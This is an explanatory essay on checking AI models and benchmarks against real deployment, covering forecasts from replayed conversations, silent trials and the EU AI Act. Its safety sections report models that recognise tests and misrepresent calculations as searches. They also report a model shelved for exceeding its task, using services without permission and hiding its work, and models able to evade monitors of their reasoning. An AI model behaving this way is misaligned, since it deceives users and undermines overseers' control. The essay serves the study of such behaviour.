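One way to avoid tests that a model can recognise as tests is to use real conversations. OpenAI introduced this method in December 2025 as "production evaluations". In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues extended it in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying information, and cut each one off after a user message. The unreleased model then wrote the next reply. Another model checked the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looked for new ones. The team used the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release, which they later measured in the same way.

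The replayed conversations looked about as much like tests to GPT-5.2 as real ones did. The table shows how often the model classified conversations as tests when asked, and how often its written reasoning mentioned an alignment test or discussed how someone might monitor or grade it.

| Source | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
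| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

GPT-5.2 identified tests largely from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from users who were trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

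OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports forecasts of how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The team finalised the forecasts before looking at the rates after release, but the forecasts included an improvement to the method made after the model came out. Together with retrospective forecasts for earlier models, they had a reported median error of a factor of 1.5, which is the error of, for example, a forecast of 15 cases per 100,000 messages when the true rate is 10.

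Williams and colleagues compared replaying real messages with OpenAI's usual safety tests, which use real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where both methods gave a forecast and the true rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying predicted the direction of change in 12 and the usual tests in 7. Since the usual tests also contain real messages, their weakness must lie partly in how OpenAI selected those messages, because prompts that made an old model fail are a poor sample of the situations in which a new one will fail.

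Replaying did not clearly beat a much simpler forecast, that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, but not on average. Williams and colleagues emphasise that it was more accurate in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That comparison favours replaying, because a forecast of no change is wrong by about that factor or more in every such case, and nobody knows in advance which cases they will be. Replaying is still useful because it can warn of large changes, which a forecast of no change cannot do.

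The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 messages and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause of such errors, the team also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Let $a$ be the forecast from the older model's conversations, $b$ the rate when GPT-5.4 replays its own, and $r$ the real rate. Then

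$$\frac{a}{r} = \frac{a}{b} \times \frac{b}{r}.$$

The forecast errors came from using conversations from before the release and from differences between the replay software and the live service. These differences caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can improve the replay software, but they can't obtain future conversations in advance.

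Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and websites that change. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex. They gave this model the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A third model, shown a real session and an imitation and asked to pick the real one, chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these aids, the figure was 11.6%.

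### What replaying misses

Old conversations can't include uses that a new model makes possible. If people start trusting a more capable model with their bank accounts, conversations from the month before will contain few examples of that use. Williams and colleagues warn that their good results across similar GPT-5 models do not show that the method would still work for a much more capable model.

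The method also can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI. A disaster that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a million replays. The method replays only one reply at a time, although the researchers saw no clear improvement when they tried several.

Privacy restrictions limit which conversations the forecasts represent. The ChatGPT study used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excluded temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic, and conversations with attached files. A bank that builds its own product on the model therefore can't assume that the forecast rates apply to its customers.

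Outsiders cannot access these records, so Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. Their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, while guessing would give 50%. WildChat may work less well for models not made by OpenAI, because its conversations came from ChatGPT. The researchers encourage other laboratories to measure how well public data predict their own models' behaviour.

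### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for ChatGPT and Codex in October, because of safety tests. *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised task and telling users what work it had done. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the model used outside services beyond its assignment without asking permission and tried to hide what it had or hadn't done.

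The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, had done very well on a related test. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The strength of a 0% result depends on the number of attempts. With 100 independent attempts, for example, a true rate of up to about 3% would be compatible with no failures. The test also covers only one known kind of failure, and its result applies only to the version of the model tested.

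A failed test is generally stronger evidence than a passed one. If recognising a test makes a model behave better, a model that still exceeds its instructions during a test would probably do at least as badly with real users. The exception is a model that misbehaves because it has inferred that nothing is at stake. Neither IANS nor Gangwar gives failure rates or describes how the tests worked, so outsiders can't judge how realistic the tests were. Nor can anyone compare the results with the model's behaviour after release, because the model was withheld. A lender likewise can't observe whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

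### What a model can do and how often it will

A good defence of artificial tests is that many were never meant to estimate how often a behaviour occurs in use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes the ability to cause harm from the tendency to do so, and notes that completing a task in a test is, by itself, little evidence of when a system will attempt it. Conversely, a million ordinary conversations in which nobody asks for help with a cyberattack cannot show whether the model could provide it.

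Knowing that a severe harm is possible can be enough to justify a safeguard. OpenAI reports in GPT-6 Astra's system card that models of its class could evade the monitors that read their reasoning. This finding rests largely on tests in which researchers instructed the models to do so, and those tests do not show how often a model would do it without being told to. The tests also matter for the forecasts, because the checks on replayed conversations often rely on a model's written reasoning to detect deception.

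A single failure in a safety test shows that the behaviour is possible under the test's conditions, but a pass may only mean that the testers chose the wrong prompts or that the model suppressed the behaviour during the test. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities could go undetected before release because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

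Developers can sometimes also use deliberately difficult inputs to estimate how often a model will misbehave. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for it, as in the reweighting formula. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is risky, and the model misbehaves in 5% of those and in no others. A million random conversations would contain about 100 risky ones and five failures. Replaying 2,000 risky conversations would produce about 100 failures, and multiplying the 5% rate by 1/10,000 gives an overall rate of one in 200,000. The second estimate is much more precise and takes far less computing, but it depends on knowing which conversations are risky and how common they are, and on the old conversations including the risks that the new model brings.

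## Ways to check a benchmark against a particular deployment

OpenAI could judge its safety forecasts because it later counted the same kinds of misbehaviour in real ChatGPT conversations. An organisation choosing a model can make a similar check beforehand. It describes the intended use, lists how that use differs from the benchmark, and draws up a shortlist from benchmark scores. It then tests the shortlist on a sample of its own cases, runs the best candidates alongside its current system without showing users their output, and tries the winner on some of its users in an online experiment. The later steps cost far more, so dropping weak candidates early saves money.

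### Stating the use and listing the differences

People who know the work can write down the intended use in a few hours. Groh suggests asking what the task is, whom it is for, when, where and why people do it, how they measure success, and whether anyone will intervene in a way that changes the inputs or the right answers. The same people can then ask who appears in the benchmark's data, who labelled the data, and when and where the makers collected it. A school that wants a digit reader, for example, would soon notice that MNIST has no digits written by children below high school age.

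Groh did not test whether teams that answer these questions choose better models. The BeyondArena results do suggest that stating the use matters, because the ranking of models changed when two datasets were split in a way that did not fit their use.

Listing the differences between a benchmark and a deployment is less reliable than testing. In Fang and colleagues' study, ImageNet accuracy helped most on the protein images, despite their obvious differences from ImageNet. Such a list can suggest why a score might not carry over, but only a test can show which differences matter.

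### Shortlisting and testing on one's own cases

Published scores are easy to consult, and the practitioners Hardy and colleagues interviewed used them mainly to compare models. The rebuilt ImageNet test showed that scores are good for identifying clearly weak models but not for separating close ones. A shortlist should therefore include every model within a few points of the leader, and preferably also the top model on the benchmark that most resembles the intended use.

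The shortlisted models then need a test on recent cases, drawn at random from the deployment and labelled by people who do the job. Labelling is most of the cost. Let $b$ be the share of cases that only the better model gets right and $c$ the share that only the other gets right. A rough rule for the number of cases needed to detect the difference is

$$n \approx \frac{8(b+c)}{(b-c)^2}.$$

If one model is right on 85% of cases and the other on 80%, with only the first right on 10% ($b$) and only the second right on 5% ($c$), testing both on the same cases takes about 480 cases. That is 40 hours of work at five minutes per case. Testing them on separate samples would take about 920 cases for each model, because one sample might happen to be harder than the other.

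A test like this can reveal unfamiliar inputs, right answers that differ from the benchmark's, and a different mix of cases. For example, Szymański and colleagues tested commercial speech recognition on real conversations.

A small private test set quickly becomes unreliable with reuse. Suppose a company tries 24 versions of its instructions to a language model on the same 100 cases, and each version is really 90% accurate. If their mistakes are independent, the highest score will be about 95% on average. Years of reuse did little harm to ImageNet's ranking of models, but ImageNet has 50,000 validation images. A company that tunes on its sample should keep some cases aside for the final choice.

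### Silent trials

In a silent trial, also called a shadow trial, a new model processes cases as they arrive, but the people making decisions do not see its predictions. The predictions therefore cannot change the outcomes, whereas sepsis alerts can when hospital staff see them.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that used ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidneys, to predict which kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery. After testing the model on a random split of stored data, the team ran it silently in the clinic from August to December 2020. Clinicians treated the infants as usual while a separate research team recorded the predictions.

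| Test | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split of stored data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial, 523 kidneys | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Same kidneys, after correcting the image format | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Second silent trial, 711 kidneys, after retraining | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

In the first trial the model flagged every kidney. The team noticed that the new patients were younger, more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, and the images looked different. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was that the stored images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Converting the new images to JPEG before the model read them restored most of its performance. A test on stored images prepared in the old way would not have revealed this problem.

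The team had used the first trial to find the fault, so that trial was no longer an independent test, and they ran a second one. In the second trial, the AUC was slightly higher than on the stored data, but specificity was lower. About four in five of the model's warnings were false, which matters to a clinic that wants to spare infants invasive tests. The team also checked the model on different groups of patients and reported a sensitivity of 100% for girls. But the trial included only six obstructed kidneys in girls, and a model with a true sensitivity of 61% would catch all six about one time in 20.

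A prediction took less than a minute, including uploading the images. In *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients*, a study of chest X-rays, a silently deployed system needed about two seconds per case on an ordinary processor. Connecting the model to live data, having staff record results, and waiting for outcomes take more time and money than computing.

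Of the 375 examinations the system processed during the X-ray trial in May and June 2020, 10.1% came from patients who deteriorated within 96 hours, compared with 20.3% in the stored test data. If the system's sensitivity and specificity were both 80%, for example, this change alone would cut the share of its warnings that were correct from about 50% to 31%.

How much a silent trial reveals depends on what its organisers measure. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports on a review that found large variations in how researchers conduct these trials and no formal guidelines. Some trials relied on measures of little clinical use, and others gave no details of how the model performed in the clinic. Even a well-run silent trial can't show how people will respond to a model. In the Nairobi clinics, it became apparent only during use that clinicians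 at first left many of the tool's warnings unresolved.

### Online experiments and interleaving

An online experiment can measure that response, but it exposes people to an unproven model and may need more people than the organisation serves. Even the later Kenyan trial, with almost 10,000 patients, was probably too small to detect a modest benefit. Large websites have enough users, and Booking.com validates every model this way.

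For models that rank items, such as search results, a first experiment with interleaving usually takes fewer resources. In a common version, a coin toss decides which of two models goes first in each round, and each model adds its highest-ranked item that is not yet on the list. The customer sees the combined list, and the company credits each purchase to the model that added the product.

If a new search model raised the share of visitors who buy something from 5% to 5.05%, an A/B test would need about 3 million visitors per group to detect the change. But people who would have bought something anyway may still prefer the new model's results. A test can measure this preference by showing each visitor a list that mixes results from the old and new models. If 55% of purchases from these lists are of products from the new model, about 800 purchases, or about 16,000 visitors, are enough to detect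 the preference. Wang, Gao and colleagues used mixed lists to compare Amazon's search models.

Interleaving measures which model's picks customers prefer, not how much more they would buy in total. It also does not suit a model that gives a single answer, such as a diagnosis.

### Measuring a benchmark's predictive validity

An organisation that has taken several models through these steps can find out whether the benchmark was worth consulting. It ranks the models by benchmark score and by field results, then compares the two orders. Spearman's rank correlation is a common measure. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks and there are $n$ models,

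$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

$\rho$ is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If only the top two of five models swap places, $\rho$ is 0.9.

High values are easy to get by chance with few models. There are $n! = n \times (n-1) \times \dots \times 1$ ways to order $n$ models, and only one matches the field results exactly. The table shows how often a random ordering would match them.

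| Models | Possible orders | Exact match by chance | Exact match or one swap of neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 2 |
| 4 | 24 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 6 |
| 5 | 120 | 1 in 120 | 1 in 24 |
| 6 | 720 | 1 in 720 | 1 in 120 |

The Danish newspaper's benchmark ranked three methods correctly except for swapping two adjacent ones, and a random order would do at least that well half the time. The popularity rule's large deficit in both tests is better evidence.

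Disagreement between benchmark and field rankings can also be weak evidence against a benchmark. Suppose a benchmark ranks five models correctly, but the field results are noisy and put each neighbouring pair in the right order 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, the two rankings will match exactly only about 41% of the time ($0.8^4$). Field results therefore need margins of error, just as benchmark scores do.

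Few organisations can put five models in front of users, but many can run five on the same cases without showing users the outputs, at little extra cost. This silent trial should include one or two models with poor benchmark scores, because a comparison of only high-scoring models can't show whether low-scoring ones would also perform poorly in deployment. The trial should be repeated when the candidate models change, since a benchmark that ranked older models accurately may not do so for newer ones.

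### Making public benchmarks more representative

Benchmark makers could save buyers some of this work. Of the ways proposed to do this, sampling test items from real use has the most direct evidence, which comes from OpenAI's production evaluations.

One way is to replace a benchmark's items regularly. Groh recommends "dynamic" benchmarks, whose makers keep producing new test data by a documented process that specifies the task, who labels the data, how to handle disagreements, which data to include, and how large each batch must be. His example is Dynabench, a platform for language tasks where people write questions to fool current models. New questions are less likely to be in a model's training data, but questions written to fool models, like the prompts in OpenAI's usual safety tests, are not a sample of what users ask. Groh presents no evidence that rankings from refreshed tests agree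 better with field results.

Documentation is a remedy that takes less work. A datasheet is a standard document in which a dataset's makers describe why and how they collected the data and what uses they consider suitable. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers who wrote datasheets for well-known datasets years after their release found warning signs that could have exposed problems earlier. Makers often leave out such details. In a survey of more than 100 papers introducing computer vision datasets, 36.6% did not describe the people who labelled the data.

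Documentation also has to be correct. A widely used dataset of German bank customers came with wrong explanations for eight of its variables. Under housing, for example, the code for renting was listed as the code for owning. These errors would not affect a ranking of models, which use only the codes, but they would mislead a bank checking whether the customers resembled its own. A researcher published a corrected version in 2019. Longjohn and colleagues recommend that websites hosting datasets require proper documentation, but they did not test whether this leads people to choose better models.

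Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, tested their proposal to replace a large collection of datasets with a few that preserve its ranking of models. They described each of 112 time-series datasets by features of its data, then selected a few by several rules, without using any model's results. One rule repeatedly adds the dataset least like those already chosen. With five datasets, the best rule produced a ranking of 35 methods that had a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with the ranking on all 112.

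Random selection did almost as well as the best rule, with an average correlation of about 0.92 compared with 0.95 over selections of 2 to 20 datasets. For recommender systems, no rule did better than random choice, which had a correlation of about 0.83. On a collection of 57 language tasks, the rule that favours dissimilar datasets preserved the overall order of models better than random choice. But it did worse on mean reciprocal rank, which measures how well a selection identifies the leading model, so it could be a worse choice for a buyer who wants only the best model.

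Gusev and Zaytsev measured how well a selection of datasets agreed with the full benchmark, not with field results. If the full benchmark represents a deployment badly, a good selection will reproduce the same misleading ranking with fewer datasets. A varied selection suits researchers who want a general ranking, but a buyer with one use probably needs the datasets most like its own data.

Organisations with similar needs could also share the cost of a realistic test. Daniel, Ibañez and colleagues (2026), in *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution*, propose a public collection of benchmarks for Latin America, which agencies could rerun whenever a new model appears. They say that making even one benchmark takes an expert in the field, a machine learning engineer, a statistician and a software developer. They have not tested whether the results would predict performance in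 use, and they leave open who would maintain the benchmarks and pay for the computing.

### Realism and comparability

Realistic data, such as patients' scans or customers' payments, are often private. A company can use such data to choose a model well, but outsiders can't check the result or compare it with their own. If the company publishes the data, developers may train later models on them.

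Realistic data also change. Suppose a model scores 80% on this year's cases and its successor scores 76% on next year's. The successor may be worse, or the cases may be harder. To find out, the company has to run the old model on the new cases, which may be impossible if the vendor has withdrawn that model. A fixed public benchmark avoids this problem but becomes less representative every year. It therefore makes sense to use a public benchmark to shortlist models and recent, private cases to make the final choice.

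### The European Union's rule on representative data

The EU's AI Act will legally require providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to pay some attention to the setting of use. Under the current wording of Article 10(4), given in the European Commission's *Article 10*, training, validation and testing data must take into account the specific "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of use, as far as the system's purpose requires. Article 10(3) also requires the data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible.

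Under the European Commission's *Article 42*, a system trained and tested on data that reflect its setting is presumed to comply with Article 10(4) of the AI Act. The rule therefore concerns ecological validity, not whether results carry over to new conditions. A provider could comply and still sell a model that fails when a hospital changes its image format, although the Act separately requires monitoring after sale.

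Article 10(4) does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates will be covered only if their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

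One reason for the delay was that the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, only one standard, on quality management, had appeared, and the rest were still in development. Until they are ready, providers have to judge for themselves what counts as "sufficiently representative."
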